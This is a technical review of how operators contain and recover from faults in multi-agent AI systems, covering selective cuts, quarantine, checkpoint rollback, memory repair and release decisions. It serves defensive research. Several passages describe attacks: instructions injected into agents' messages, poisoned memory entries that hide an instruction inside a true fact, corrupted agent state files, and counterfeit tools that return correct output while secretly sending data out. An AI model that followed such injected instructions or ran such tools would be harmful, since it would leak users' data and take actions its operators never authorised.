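Full quarantine stops everything a tainted agent does, even if only a few of its actions could cause lasting harm. An operator can instead leave the agent running and block only the routes from tainted data to protected actions. In the purchasing example, this stops the wrong order while the support session keeps answering customers.

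Data on ordinary agents suggests that few actions would need blocking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made with the company's models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's model Claude judged each call from the context of that call alone, and software engineering made up nearly half the sample. An agent under injected instructions may attempt irreversible actions far more often. The 0.8% also excludes reversible mistakes that still do harm, such as a wrong memo that a colleague acts on before anyone corrects it.

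### Holding the protected actions of tainted agents

In the simplest version of this response, which needs no calculation, the operator finds the tainted tasks in the provenance record, as for quarantine, and holds every protected action they attempt. Everything else continues, including the tainted tasks' messages to other agents. An untainted payroll task can still pay salaries, which a block on all protected actions would prevent.

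Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested a similar rule on single agents in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, independently of Airlock. They ran agents on the AgentDojo tasks under two policies. The first required a person to approve every consequential action. The second required approval only if the action failed a check on the data it was based on, usually because the agent had already read something untrusted. Under the second policy, the share of tasks that agents finished without any approval rose from 24.3% to 35.5% for o3-mini and from 35.1% to 43.4% for GPT-5.

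The gain is modest because agents often have to read untrusted data before acting. In a second benchmark, where agents used websites containing other people's posts, the narrower policy saved almost no approvals. These experiments had no alert and treated all outside data as untrusted. With an alert that identified one source, the rule would treat less data as untrusted, so it would probably hold fewer actions.

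A false alarm under this rule still loses the operator some legitimate work. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a gate that checks both an agent's permissions and the origin of the data in each action. The gate refused at least one action in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Eleven scenarios are too few for a reliable rate, but a false alarm would block harmless actions in the same way.

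Some of these actions could go ahead if the system generated the decision again. Costa and colleagues mention a method that identifies which messages influenced a model's response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone. Suppose the support agent wants to refund a customer for a late delivery. If the memo didn't influence that decision, the system could make it again without the memo and allow the refund. This wouldn't help with the wrong order, which depends on the wrong price.

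The rule's main weakness is that tainted agents can still taint others, whose protected actions the operator must then hold as well. Zhan and colleagues compared the rule with the more elaborate selective cut in 2,700 pairs of simulated runs. The two had the same outcome on leaks in 839 of the 840 pairs where tainted tasks did not actively spread the contamination. In the other 1,860 pairs, the rule had 5.3 percentage points fewer clean runs and kept 6.2 points less healthy work. Also revoking the tainted tasks' permission to send anything out reduced these differences to about 0.3 and 0.1 points. The researchers report no results for the rule on real machines.

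Taint can also spread through ordinary cooperation. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated systems in which a label for sensitive data passes to every agent exposed to it and is never removed. The study measured the share of tool calls that introduced the label or ran under it, since a strict rule might block those calls. In most layouts, the gap between this share and the minimum needed for the job widened as jobs grew longer.

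In the simulation, sending data through a coordinator spread the label more than direct links did, because the coordinator picked up the label on everything it relayed. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the loss, but some loss remained even when every agent could communicate directly with the agents it needed. The simulation used no language models, and its labels marked sensitive data rather than faults, but a rule based on exposure would treat a wrong price the same way as sensitive data.

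### The graph that the selective cut works on

The selective cut searches for the least disruptive way to interrupt every route from tainted data to a protected action. The provenance record describes reads that have already happened, so the search can't use it directly. Zhan and colleagues therefore build a second graph containing only what can still happen, including running tasks, tasks that have not started, unread results and pending actions.

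The graph also includes every action that a task's permissions allow it to take next. If the support agent had permission to issue refunds, and refunds were protected, the graph would contain a route from the memo to a refund even if no customer had asked for one. The cut would have to block that route too.

Leaving finished work out of the second graph keeps it small. In a simulation with 40 workflow instances, the provenance record grew from 310 to 8,164 entries, while the second graph shrank from 371 to 311.

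The controller can interrupt a route with several kinds of switch:

| Switch | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| Hold one event | a single order, message or result |
| Filter at the destination | all actions on one target under a particular credential |
| Revoke a permission | every outside action that depends on it |
| Hold outgoing actions | all outside actions by a task that would take effect at once |
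| Pause a task | everything the task could still send or do |
| Block a destination | all actions on one target, whichever agent they come from |

A hold on immediate actions doesn't cover an order already scheduled for later, so that order needs to be paused or blocked at its destination separately.

### How the controller chooses switches

Each switch has a penalty that roughly estimates the healthy work it would stop. Every penalty starts at 0.01 so the controller doesn't use more switches than necessary. The controller adds the computing weight of each healthy task the switch would halt, including tasks waiting for a halted one. It also adds 0.5 for each healthy task that a revoked permission would restrict, and an amount for expected future requests if the agent runs a long-lived service.

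Tainted work counts as zero, so the 16 healthy units in the purchasing example's support session add nothing to the legitimate work lost by pausing it, unless the controller classes the session as a long-lived service. The cut leaves the session running mainly because the session leads to no protected action.

The controller then solves this problem:

minimise Σ c(a) over all switches a in C, so that no path leads from s to t in G after removing every R̂(a)

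Here, G is the graph of what can still happen, s stands for the tainted tasks and t for the protected actions. C is the chosen set of switches, and c(a) is the cost of switch a. R̂(a) is the set of connections that switch a can block in time, according to the deadline rule:

R̂(a) = {e in R(a) : t_now + β + L(a) < d(e)}

R(a) contains all the connections that the switch could block if there were no time limit. For each connection e, d(e) is the earliest time at which something could pass through it. L(a) is the expected delay at the site that must apply the switch, and β is an allowance for planning. Zhan and colleagues set β to 50 milliseconds and L to 400 milliseconds. They had first planned for a delay of 150 milliseconds, but in pilot runs the 99th-percentile delay ranged from 187 to 329 milliseconds across the three sites.

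To see the effect of these rules on the purchase order, add two tasks to the example. A healthy budget task with eight units left is waiting for the order task to finish. The purchasing agent is also preparing a second, correct order under the same permission. If one unit adds one to the cost, the controller has these choices:

| Switch | Healthy work affected | Cost | In time if due in 2 seconds | In time if due in 300 milliseconds |
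|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the wrong order | none | 0.01 | yes | no |
| Revoke the agent's permission to order | the second order | 0.51 | yes | no |
| Pause the agent's work on the wrong order | the waiting budget task | 8.01 | yes | no |

The planning allowance and the site delay add up to 450 milliseconds. If the order is due in two seconds, all three switches are in time, and the controller chooses the least disruptive one, holding the order.

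If the order is due in 300 milliseconds, no switch is guaranteed to block it in time, so the problem has no solution. The controller still sends its commands and adds a wider hold on everything that could leave the tainted tasks. These commands may arrive in time, because most take much less than 400 milliseconds. If the order goes out before they arrive, it counts as a leak.

Delays can also differ between sites. Suppose the site that places orders and checks permissions is busy, with an expected delay of 2.3 seconds, while the purchasing agent runs on another computer with the usual delay. The hold and the revocation would both come too late for an order due in two seconds. The pause would take 0.45 seconds, so the controller would choose it even though it interrupts more legitimate work, provided the agent had not yet sent the order.

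The evidence that the deadline rule prevents leaks is thin. When Zhan and colleagues slowed control commands by up to four seconds, no run with the rule leaked, but only one of 12 runs without it leaked at the longest delay.

### Why the problem is hard in general but easy with nested switches

If every connection had its own switch, this would be an ordinary minimum-cut problem, which computers solve quickly. It becomes harder when one switch with a single weight blocks many connections. *Approximating the Weighted Minimum Label s-t Cut Problem* (2020) describes that version as NP-hard, so no known method can always quickly find the set of switches with the lowest total weight, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

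The problem is hard because switches can block overlapping sets of routes. Suppose one switch blocks routes 1 and 2, another blocks routes 2 and 3, and a third blocks routes 3 and 4. It is easy to see that the first and third together block all four routes, but with hundreds of overlapping switches, there are too many combinations to check. Zhan and colleagues prove that their problem includes set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item.

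The proof implies that no fast method can guarantee an approximation better than about ln n times the minimum for n routes, unless P = NP, which would overturn a basic assumption of computer science. For 1,000 routes, that is about seven times the minimum. *The Landscape of Minimum Label Cut (Hedge Connectivity) Problem* (2019) had already derived a limit of the same form for overlapping switches.

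Most of Airlock's switches avoid this difficulty because they are nested. Pausing a task blocks everything that holding its outgoing actions would block, and holding them blocks everything that revoking one of the task's permissions would block at that moment. For any two switches at the same point in the graph, therefore, either one blocks everything the other does or they block nothing in common.

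This lets the controller treat the graph as a network of pipes. Each switch becomes a pipe whose capacity equals the switch's cost, and nested switches become pipes in a row. Flow from the order task to the supplier passes through the pipe for pausing the task, which has a capacity of 8.01, and then the pipe for holding the order, whose capacity of 0.01 limits the flow. A standard theorem states that the largest flow through such a network equals the smallest total capacity that must be removed to stop the flow, so one maximum-flow calculation finds which switches to use. The calculation took 0.022 to 0.031 milliseconds in the tests. Building the graph and solving the problem took about a tenth of a second in total.

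The ordering permission in the example is an exception, because revoking it would affect two tasks. The controller calculates the minimum cut with such a switch on and again with it off. For up to 12 exceptions, it tries every combination of settings, which takes at most 4,096 calculations. It passes larger cases to a general optimisation program.

The tests show no sign that finding the exact minimum saved more work than a simpler method. The simpler method, which Zhan and colleagues also ran, repeatedly chooses the switch that loses the least work per connection blocked. In 16 combinations of workload and alert time, the exact method kept more work in two, less in three and about the same in 11. Most tainted branches in these workflows had only one or two places to cut, so the methods often chose the same ones. The exact calculation is very fast, though, so using it adds little delay.

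### Holding widely, confirming, then releasing

The agents keep working while the controller puts the cut in place. A tainted task could pass the wrong price to another agent just before its hold arrives, and the cut would then be in the wrong place. Zhan and colleagues deal with this in three steps:

1. At the alert, the controller applies a first cut and labels every task on the tainted side of it. From then on, sites hold anything new that a labelled task tries to send out. If a protected action is due too soon for the cut, the controller also applies the wider hold.
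2. Each site confirms its holds and reports how far its log had got when it applied them. The controller reads every log up to that point, adds any newly tainted tasks, and checks that no route to a protected action remains.
3. The controller recalculates the cheapest cut from this fuller information and applies any switch that is still missing. It then lifts each hold it no longer needs, provided the remaining switches still block every route.

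Like Liu and Jajodia's method for databases, this method starts with broad containment and narrows it later. If a site does not respond or its log is late, the controller marks the result undetermined and keeps all holds. Permissions that were revoked too hastily are not restored.

A hold also has to work at the point where an action takes effect. Khan found that in five of six agent frameworks, pausing one action for approval did not stop a parallel action in the same step. Airlock's sites check for holds again immediately before carrying out an action.

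The researchers prove that after the confirmation in step two, no tainted action can take effect at a protected destination, even while the controller is lifting holds. The proof goes through every kind of event that could follow and shows that none can open a route from tainted data to a protected destination. A new action by a labelled task starts on hold, an action by an unlabelled task has no route from tainted data, and the controller may lift a hold only if the cut works without it.

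The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The alert names every true origin of the fault.
- Every message and outside action passes through a site that can log and block it.
- The sites, their logs and the controller may crash or lose contact but never report anything false.
- The agents do not try to defeat the controls.
- The controller has read every site's log up to the required point, and every task on the tainted side has a label.

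Once the cut is confirmed, the guarantee holds even if the estimates of deadlines and lost work are wrong. Wrong estimates may still make the controller stop too much healthy work or take longer to confirm the cut.

In a small computer model of the protocol, when the controller labelled only part of the tainted side, 31 of 400 runs leaked after it confirmed containment. None did with the full protocol. On real machines, none of the 279 runs in which the controller confirmed containment leaked afterwards.

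In the smart-home service, revoking the assistant's permission to command devices was enough. If the assistant could also have delegated work to another agent with that permission, the controller would have had to pause the assistant or track the taint in everything it delegated. An agent with a lasting memory also needs extra care.

### How the cut compares with full quarantine

Neither response leaked in any of the runs behind this table, all of which come from Zhan and colleagues:

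| Measure | Full quarantine | Selective cut |
|---|---|---|
| Kept work in the main comparison, 54 runs (median) | 83% | 100% |
| Kept work at the highest rate of spread, 10 runs | 54% | 100% |
| Correct answers in the meeting-room test, of 6, with the fault in the top-level plan | 0 | 5 |
| Tainted answers per smart-home run after an early alert | 0 | 35.6 |
| Tainted answers per smart-home run after a late alert | 0 | 32.6 |
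| Control messages in the main comparison (median) | 12 | 26.5 |

The first row exaggerates the difference in ordinary workflows. Across 48 matched pairs of runs, the cut kept an average of 4.3 percentage points more work. The 95% interval ran from 1.8 points less to 10.6 points more, and the p-value was 0.185, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Results varied widely between workloads. The cut kept at least five points more work than full quarantine in five of the 16 combinations of workload and alert time, and at least five points less in two. Its largest gain was 51.5 points, in one of the random workflows after a late alert. In another, also after a late alert, it kept 30.9 points less. A company with a few fixed workflows would learn more by testing both responses on those workflows than from the average.

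The lighter form of quarantine, which holds tainted files and actions but doesn't pause tasks, is another option in such workflows. Zhan and colleagues had predicted that the cut would contain more of the runs in which tainted tasks were spreading the contamination than the lighter quarantine would. In the main comparison, both contained all 12 of those runs, and the lighter quarantine needed far fewer control messages.

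The evidence for the cut is much stronger at the highest rate of spread. There, the cut kept all the healthy work in all ten runs, 46 points more than full quarantine, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0019). The researchers credit the whole set of controls, including the labels on tainted tasks and the narrower switches, rather than the minimum-cost calculation alone.

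However, all ten runs used the same cross-team workflow, and the two responses kept about the same amount of work when contamination spread more slowly. In the 1,860 simulated pairs with active spread, the cut had 0.91 points more clean runs but kept 0.76 points less work. Both differences are statistically reliable but too small to matter to most operators. The large gain therefore probably depends on conditions like those in the cross-team workflow, where contamination spreads quickly but healthy work can continue behind the cut.

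### Wrong answers from agents that keep working

Letting the meeting-room assistant continue was clearly useful with every model tested. Users would probably prefer an assistant that gets one in six answers wrong to one that gives no answers, unless an error sent them to the wrong room for an important meeting.

Containment is harder in the smart-home service. After a late alert, the assistant gave almost as many tainted answers with its protected actions blocked as it did with no containment, because the operator had not included answers among those actions.

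An operator could also protect the answers, but every answer from a tainted memory would then be held, and the assistant would be as silent as under full quarantine. The cut keeps its advantage in a service like this only if the operator accepts some wrong answers. That advantage also depends on a complete list of protected actions. If the operator omits an action that can do serious harm, a tainted agent can still take it, whereas full quarantine would have paused the agent.

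### Failure to confirm containment with 63 agents

In the stress test with 63 agents, the controller did not confirm containment in any of the 22 runs. It usually chose its switches within half a second, but step two requires it to read every site's log up to the moment of the hold, and the central log was too far behind.

As designed, the controller never reported a success it could not confirm, and it lifted no holds during the runs. But 79 wrong actions took effect after the alerts, because the controller could not hold the actions of readers it had not yet identified. The theorem covers only what happens after confirmation, so these actions don't contradict it, but they mean that its guarantee never applied in a system of this size.

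| Sites | Runs | Runs with confirmed containment | Runs without a leak | Wrong actions after the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 32 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 59 |
| 63 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Zhan and colleagues tested only the selective cut at this scale. Full quarantine can start before confirmation, but it relies on the same central log to trace readers, so it would probably have missed many of them too.

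The researchers estimate that the prototype can handle at most roughly ten agents on three computers. They suggest dividing log collection among several coordinators, but have not tested this. A divided log might keep up better, but the controller would still have to combine its parts before confirming that no route remained.

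## Undoing the damage and releasing what was held

All the responses so far try to stop wrong actions before they take effect. If an operator can undo an action, a leak does less harm, so containment can be narrower or start later. In the purchasing example, suppose the supplier accepts free cancellations for 24 hours. The operator could stop only the research agent, leave every other agent running, and cancel the wrong order once someone had traced it. Few of the tool calls that Anthropic examined appeared irreversible, so operators could probably undo many mistakes.

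However, others may rely on a reversible mistake before anyone corrects it, and undoing can destroy legitimate work, just as stopping can.

Some damage has to be undone even when containment succeeds. Once the assistant in the smart-home service had stored the wrong schedule, Airlock could block its lamp commands but not repair its memory. Zhan and colleagues say that restoring correct answers would require a separate rollback.

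### Returning to a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state, including the agents' memories and their place in the plan. To recover, the operator loads the last checkpoint from before the bad output, removes the fault, and reruns everything after that point. The operator only needs to know when the fault entered and doesn't need a record of who read what.

Zhan and colleagues tested this method with LangGraph's checkpoint feature on three of their workflows. No wrong action took effect after the alert in any of the 18 ordinary runs, or in the six where tainted tasks actively spread the contamination. In the median run, all the healthy work finished, but only 16% of it counted as kept. LangGraph reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 outside actions. In matched runs, the selective cut kept 82 percentage points more work.

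The delay was smaller than these figures suggest. After a late alert, the workflow took 7% longer than without a fault, while the researchers had predicted at least 20%. The main drawback of rollback in these tests was therefore the repeated work and actions. If language models replaced the scripted workers, every repeated task would also need new model calls and might produce a different result.

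Repeating actions outside the system can do harm. Switching a lamp on twice makes no difference, but suppose a payroll run has paid 40 of 100 employees when the operator rolls the system back. The restored state has no record of those payments, so the rerun pays the same 40 people again. Operators usually prevent this by attaching an identifier to each payment, so that the bank's software can refuse a second request with the same identifier. This works only if the rerun produces the same identifiers, so it would fail with an agent that invents new ones each time.

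LangGraph also lets an operator block the faulty step and resume without rolling back. Bad output still leaked in 12 of 18 ordinary runs and 3 of 6 runs with active spread, probably because tasks that had already read it kept using it.

Zhan and colleagues compared seven frameworks and protocols. A2A and MCP have no rollback. CrewAI and LangGraph can return to a checkpoint, but they then rerun every later step. AutoGen, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Semantic Kernel can save and restore some of their own state, but restoring it doesn't reverse anything an agent has done outside the framework.

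### Choosing the state to restore

A checkpoint helps only if it was saved before the fault. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for agents that run on a user's own computer and keep their memory, instructions and settings in files. An agent must be allowed to change at least some of these files, so an attacker who controls the agent can corrupt them without breaking any access rule.

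The researchers listed 23 types of corruption, which differ in what the attacker alters, how, and by how much. They also ran agents on coding, knowledge work, system operations and general assistance to see what legitimate changes the agents made. Backups that the agent had no permission to write to survived the attacks and could be used to undo every corruption tested. But how to choose a trustworthy version to restore remained unsolved, and the amount of legitimate state that a rollback could lose varied by type of work.

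Choosing which version to restore is difficult because an agent can write a malicious note and a useful one to the same file in the same way, leaving the operating system no way to distinguish them. Restoring too recent a version brings the corruption back, while going too far back also erases preferences and notes that the agent had recorded correctly.

Restoring a saved copy loses the legitimate updates the agent made after the copy was saved. If the agent makes λ of these an hour, the operator loses about λ(t_rollback − t_checkpoint). For example, if an agent makes six legitimate updates an hour, the system saves a copy every hour, and the operator discovers a fault five hours after it began, the last clean copy is five to six hours old and restoring it loses 30 to 36 updates. Saving a copy every minute would reduce this only to about 30, because most of the loss comes from the delay in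 discovering the fault.

Restoring a checkpoint can also revive an approval that is no longer valid. For example, a manager approves an order at 9:40, the system saves a checkpoint at 9:45, and the manager withdraws the approval at 10:20 after noticing the price. If the operator restores the checkpoint at 10:30, the agent's memory contains the approval but not the withdrawal. Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back an approval for a single payment that the agent has already used, which would authorise a second payment.

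*Always-On Agents* describes how a stored record can authorise later actions, although its authority was fixed in the past and systems rarely check it again. One remedy is to keep approvals, withdrawals and revoked credentials in a separate register that a rollback does not change. The resumed agent has to check this register before its first external action, and the operator asks for a new approval if circumstances have changed.

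### Repeating only the affected work

Recovery systems designed for computer intrusions can undo an attack's effects without rolling everything back. Taser (Goel et al., 2005) traces which files an attack affected and restores them, leaving unrelated changes in place. Retro (Kim et al., 2010) also reruns legitimate actions that the attack influenced.

In the purchasing example, selective re-execution would start by correcting the price table and running the memo task again. If the part of the memo that the support session used did not change, the session's answers would stand and the repair could stop there. Otherwise, the system would regenerate the answers that relied on that part. Payroll and invoice filing would continue throughout.

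Stopping the repair at an unchanged result saves work when programs are deterministic. A language model may word the memo differently on every run even if no fact has changed, and an exact comparison would then trigger reruns of everything that depends on the memo. Comparing the meaning requires a judgement that could miss a changed price. Zhan and colleagues also class Taser and Retro as offline repair, meaning they clean up after an incident instead of blocking actions during it.

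Few agent systems could support either kind of rollback. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined, or about 6%. The collection isn't exhaustive, and it consists of research literature, so the figure isn't an estimate for commercial products. The survey explains part of the gap by the way agents store what they know:

| Where the information is | Why rollback is difficult |
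|---|---|
| The model's own weights | nobody can remove one fact as they would a row in a database |
| The text currently in the model's view | it has no built-in record of sources, and old text drops out |
| An index searched by similarity | an entry can be deleted, but the index can't return to an earlier date |
| A log that only grows | it can be replayed, but removing old entries breaks the record of origins |

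Deleting a document from a search index also leaves its influence in summaries and saved prompts. One system in the survey, Engram, avoids some of these problems by recording both when a fact was true and when the system stored it. It marks outdated facts as invalid instead of erasing them, so an agent can retrieve what the store contained at an earlier time. Someone still has to repair whatever other agents built on that earlier content.

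### Reversing actions in the outside world

Restoring a checkpoint changes only the operator's own records. To reverse a wrong order, someone has to take a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the old one, such as cancelling the order or refunding the charge.

GoEX (Patil and colleagues, 2024) lets people judge an agent's action after it has happened. They can undo it if an undo exists, and otherwise rely on limits that kept the possible damage small. Atomix (Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) applies database transactions to agents' tool calls. It delays the effects it can hold back until it is safe to make them final, and compensates for the others if the transaction fails. Zhan and colleagues describe both as ways to undo the actions of a single agent. On its own, such a system could reverse the wrong order but would not find the memo or the support session.

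Compensation rarely reverses an action completely. The supplier may charge a fee or may already have cut the paper to size. A correction can't make a customer forget a confidential figure, and it may arrive after the customer has acted on a wrong answer. Locking a door again doesn't remove someone who came in while it was open. Checkpoints, re-execution and transactions can't reverse these effects either, so an operator can prevent them only by stopping the action beforehand.

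The compensating action also needs permission. If the operator has revoked the purchasing agent's access to the supplier, the agent can't cancel the order either. A person or an untainted agent must do it. An operator who plans to rely on cancellations should set up a separate way to make them before an incident.

A fixed delay can leave time to cancel some actions that would otherwise be irreversible. If every payment waits an hour before it leaves, an alert within that hour is early enough to stop it. But the delay also holds up the many legitimate payments. It suits actions that can wait, such as a monthly payroll, better than ones that someone wants done immediately, such as switching on a lamp.

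The operator has to justify late or narrow containment separately for each type of action. It could let orders through as long as they can be cancelled for free, but would need to hold payments that can't be recovered.

### Repairing an agent's memory

A wrong memory can survive the deletion of its source. If the support agent read the wrong price, quoted it to a customer and saved a note about the quote, removing the memo from its memory leaves the note in place. The next time the customer calls, the agent may repeat the price. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, designed a repair for this situation. It starts when a person or detector has already identified the faulty memories, and it works in five steps:

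1. The system builds a graph from the agent's log. The graph connects memories to the claims, plans, tool calls, answers and new memories that depended on them.
2. It follows the graph forward from the faulty memories and marks everything it reaches. A step that merely happened later is not marked.
3. It spares marked items that also have an independent source.
4. It deletes the faulty memories, sets aside unsupported memories that repeat a specific fact from them, and declares the unsupported steps invalid.
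5. It reruns only those invalid steps that the final answer needs, then writes a new answer.

The test in step three decides how much legitimate work the repair keeps. With F as the faulty memories and A₀ as everything marked in step two, the rule for a claim, plan, answer or memory change v is:

supported(v) ⇔ v has a direct source p with p ∉ F ∪ A₀, where p is not a user's request

An item needs only one good source to pass. A claim based on both the memo and the supplier's own quotation would pass, and so would a travel plan with a sound source for the destination but only a faulty memory for the budget. This rule lets some wrong items through to avoid discarding right ones.

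Wang and colleagues planted outdated, malicious, misattributed or badly summarised memories in 150 shopping, travel and customer support cases. They compared their method with clearing the whole memory and with a language model that judged what to repair. They also checked whether the fault returned when the user asked the same thing again with the repaired memory. The counts below follow from their percentages:

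| Repair | Correct answer, of 150 | Still correct when asked again | Harmless memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 61 | 49 | 0% | 4.0 |
| Let a language model judge | 116 | 102 | 100% | 9.8 |
| Follow dependencies, rerun what the answer needs | 128 | 94 | 100% | 5.7 |
| Follow dependencies, rerun nearly every step | 126 | 117 | 100% | 24.0 |

The targeted repair most often produced a correct answer immediately, in 85.3% of cases compared with 77.3% for the language-model judge. But the fault returned in 26.6% of its successful repairs, compared with 12.1% for the judge, so the judge produced more repairs that lasted. Rerunning nearly every step did best but took more than four times as many model calls. Which method uses fewer resources overall depends on whether anyone will use the repaired memory again.

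Outdated memories caused most of the trouble, returning after 78.1% of the repairs that had at first succeeded. The tests also provide little evidence about cleaning up derived memories, because 141 of the 143 candidates passed the lenient support test and the method set none aside. Most of the benefit came from deleting memories already known to be bad and rerunning the steps that had produced them.

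In a second set of 50 cases, most with several faulty memories, the targeted repair recovered 68% and the next best method 54%. The fault returned after only 5.9% of the targeted method's successful repairs. All these results come from single runs with GPT-4o, an old model, and depend on a complete log. The researchers also claim only to repair the agent's own records, since the method can't undo actions the agent has taken outside them.

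Automatic repair can fail when good and bad information share one entry. *memorywire* (2026), a proposal for a common format for agents' memory operations, reports a test with 30 malicious entries of five types. It scores each repair as:

RC = 2 × ER × UR / (ER + UR) × RR

ER measures how much of the poison the repair removes, UR how much useful memory it keeps, and RR how well it prevents the poison from reappearing. The score is zero for doing nothing, which makes ER zero, and for wiping the memory, which makes UR zero.

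Some entries hid an instruction inside a true fact, and no automatic method removed any of them without also destroying useful memory. For example, a note might correctly give a supplier's invoice date and add that its invoices need no checking. Deleting the note would also delete the date, so the recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to review. Filters that look for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because the false facts sounded plausible. Provenance and rollback were more useful against these false facts.

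### Regenerating a result without the tainted message

When an agent is asked to correct its own mistake, which seems simpler than repairing its memory, the tainted text may influence the second attempt too. Xu, Fan and colleagues tested this in *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026), using a planning agent that passed information to a coding agent. An attacker added an unauthorised instruction to the planner's message, such as to send the result to an outside address.

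When a check outside the model rejects the program, the method discards the program and the message. It then breaks the message into claims and keeps only those that trusted records support. A new prompt contains the original task, the confirmed claims, the permitted effects and the type of violation, but none of the message's original wording. The coding agent tries again, and the new program must pass the same check before release. If no attempt passes within a fixed limit, the system releases nothing.

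The researchers allowed each approach at most two generations. When the coding agent could still see the tainted message and the rejected program, at most 8.5% of cases ended with a working program that did nothing unauthorised. Dropping the whole message raised this to 25–87%, depending on the model and the tasks. The agent didn't need the message for these tasks. For two of the three models, a fresh attempt from the trusted task alone did slightly better than the full method.

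The full method was more useful when the message contained a detail the coding agent needed. In the best case, it succeeded in 63.0% of trials, compared with 18.5% when the system dropped the message. It did better than dropping the message with all three models and both ways of connecting the agents, though by as little as two percentage points.

In all of these tasks, the researchers had put the correct detail in the trusted records. In the purchasing example, the same method would work if the system could check the price against the supplier's quotation. If the research agent had obtained the price in an unrecorded phone call, the system would have nothing to check it against and would have to omit the price.

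Xu and colleagues also ran AgentDojo and recorded no successful attacks in 2,240 attacked trials, with 1,607 tasks completed safely. The comparison with an undefended agent is hard to interpret. Without an attack, the undefended agent safely completed only nine of 120 tasks, while the defended agent completed 88. A defence shouldn't improve ordinary work that much, so the undefended setup probably had other problems.

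### Why a correct output does not clear an agent

Once an operator has repaired or held something, they must still decide what to release. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *SINGED* why checking that the suspect's output is correct is not enough. They cite an incident on Hugging Face in which someone copied the description and functions of OpenAI's tool for removing personal information, then added software that stole data. Such a counterfeit can return a correctly redacted document while sending the original to a thief.

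The researchers built harmless versions of this trap in a closed test environment. For each task, an agent could choose among three programs with similar names and identical outputs. One also did something forbidden, such as sending data, writing outside its folder or reading an unrelated file. The tasks included redacting documents, transcribing speech and converting tables.

Across 20 models, agents completed the task in 1,412 of 1,500 trials and ran the counterfeit in 167. All 167 produced the correct output, so about 12% of the correct outputs came from a compromised run. The paper also proves that better output checks can't solve this problem. If a clean run and a compromised run return the same result for the same request, an inspector who sees only the request and the result has the same evidence in both cases. When the two kinds of run are equally likely, no test based on that evidence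 can do better than guessing.

An operator can release a file without releasing the agent that wrote it. For example, other agents can use a table once someone has checked every price in it against the suppliers' quotations. Before letting the agent resume, the operator also needs to know which programs it ran, what they read and where they sent data. In these tests, a log of events in the closed environment provided that information, but a real operator may not know in advance which effects to look for.

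Inspecting the programs before running them helped but wasn't reliable. In one comparison, requiring the agent to compare all three candidates reduced counterfeit runs from 132 to 24 out of 323. Agents missed the forbidden code more often when it was in a separate file that the program imported. A control that forced them to read every imported file still left one counterfeit run in 132.

An operator who rolls back to a checkpoint and repeats the task with the same list of programs may well see the agent run the counterfeit program again. Agents ran the counterfeit in 162 of 500 trials when it appeared first in the list, but in only five of 1,000 when it appeared second or third. Seven models that had always avoided the counterfeit when they had alternatives still ran it in 55 of 175 trials when it was the only program available. The operator should therefore remove the counterfeit before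 the rerun rather than rely on the agent to reject it.

### Clearing repaired data

Under Airlock's rule, an agent that opens the incorrect price table to fix it becomes tainted, and so does the corrected file it saves as version two. A second agent that checks version two also becomes tainted, so further repairs never clear the file.

Under an untested remedy that Zhan and colleagues call endorsement, a person's approval would end the file's taint. The approval should cover only one version of one file, because the agent that made the repair may still have the old price in its memory. The approver also needs evidence from outside the tainted branch, such as the supplier's quotation. If the approver checks only the corrected entry in version two, any other error in the table will spread as clean data.

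Building a new file from clean sources can avoid the endorsement. An agent that has never read the faulty table could compile another from the original quotations, and the result would count as untainted under the provenance rule. This means redoing the research agent's legitimate work along with the faulty part, so it makes more sense for a short price table than for a month of analysis.

Even with a clean table, the operator shouldn't simply lift every hold. The held order still contains the wrong price, so the operator has to cancel it and issue a new one. The memo needs rewriting, and someone has to remove the wrong price from the support session's memory before it continues, or start a new session without it. Other held actions may be correct but no longer wanted, such as a message about a meeting that has already taken place.

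## Choosing the scope by comparing expected losses

The right containment scope varies from one alert to the next. An operator with a reliable alert and a large payment about to leave should accept more lost work than one whose detector is usually wrong. To compare responses, the operator can put a price on each outcome, weight it by its probability, and choose the response with the lowest expected loss. Six quantities determine the result:

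- the chance that the alert is right
- how far the taint has spread
- the chance that an agent read the bad output without the log showing it
- the harm that a leak would do
- the value of the work that a response stops
- whether that work is lost or only delayed

People who prefer different responses often disagree about these quantities without stating them. Someone who would stop everything probably thinks that unlogged readers are likely and leaks are severe. Stopping only the suspect makes sense to someone who expects early alerts, frequent false alarms or mistakes that are easy to undo. The selective cut suits an operator who trusts the log and can tolerate some wrong answers.

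### Cost models for computer intrusions

Security researchers faced the same choice when they began to automate responses to break-ins. Lee, Fan and colleagues (2002), in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, compared the damage an attack would do with the cost of responding to it. They gave each type of attack a relative price:

| Attack | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
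| Taking full control of a machine | 100 | 40 to 60 |
| Gaining a user's access from outside | 50 | 20 to 40 |
| Denial of service | 30 | 10 to 15 |
| Probing the network for information | 2 | 5 to 7 |

The estimated damage from an attack and the estimated loss from responding to it both rise with the importance of the target, from a factor of one for a Windows workstation to five for a firewall. The system responds only if the damage would be at least as large as the loss from responding. Otherwise, it just logs the attack.

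On test data from a simulated military network, this rule reduced the total loss by about 9% compared with responding to every detected intrusion. Probing is the only attack in the table that causes a smaller loss than the response does, so the saving probably came from not responding to probes. Accuracy was a poor guide to total loss, because the detection model with the fewest errors did not have the lowest loss.

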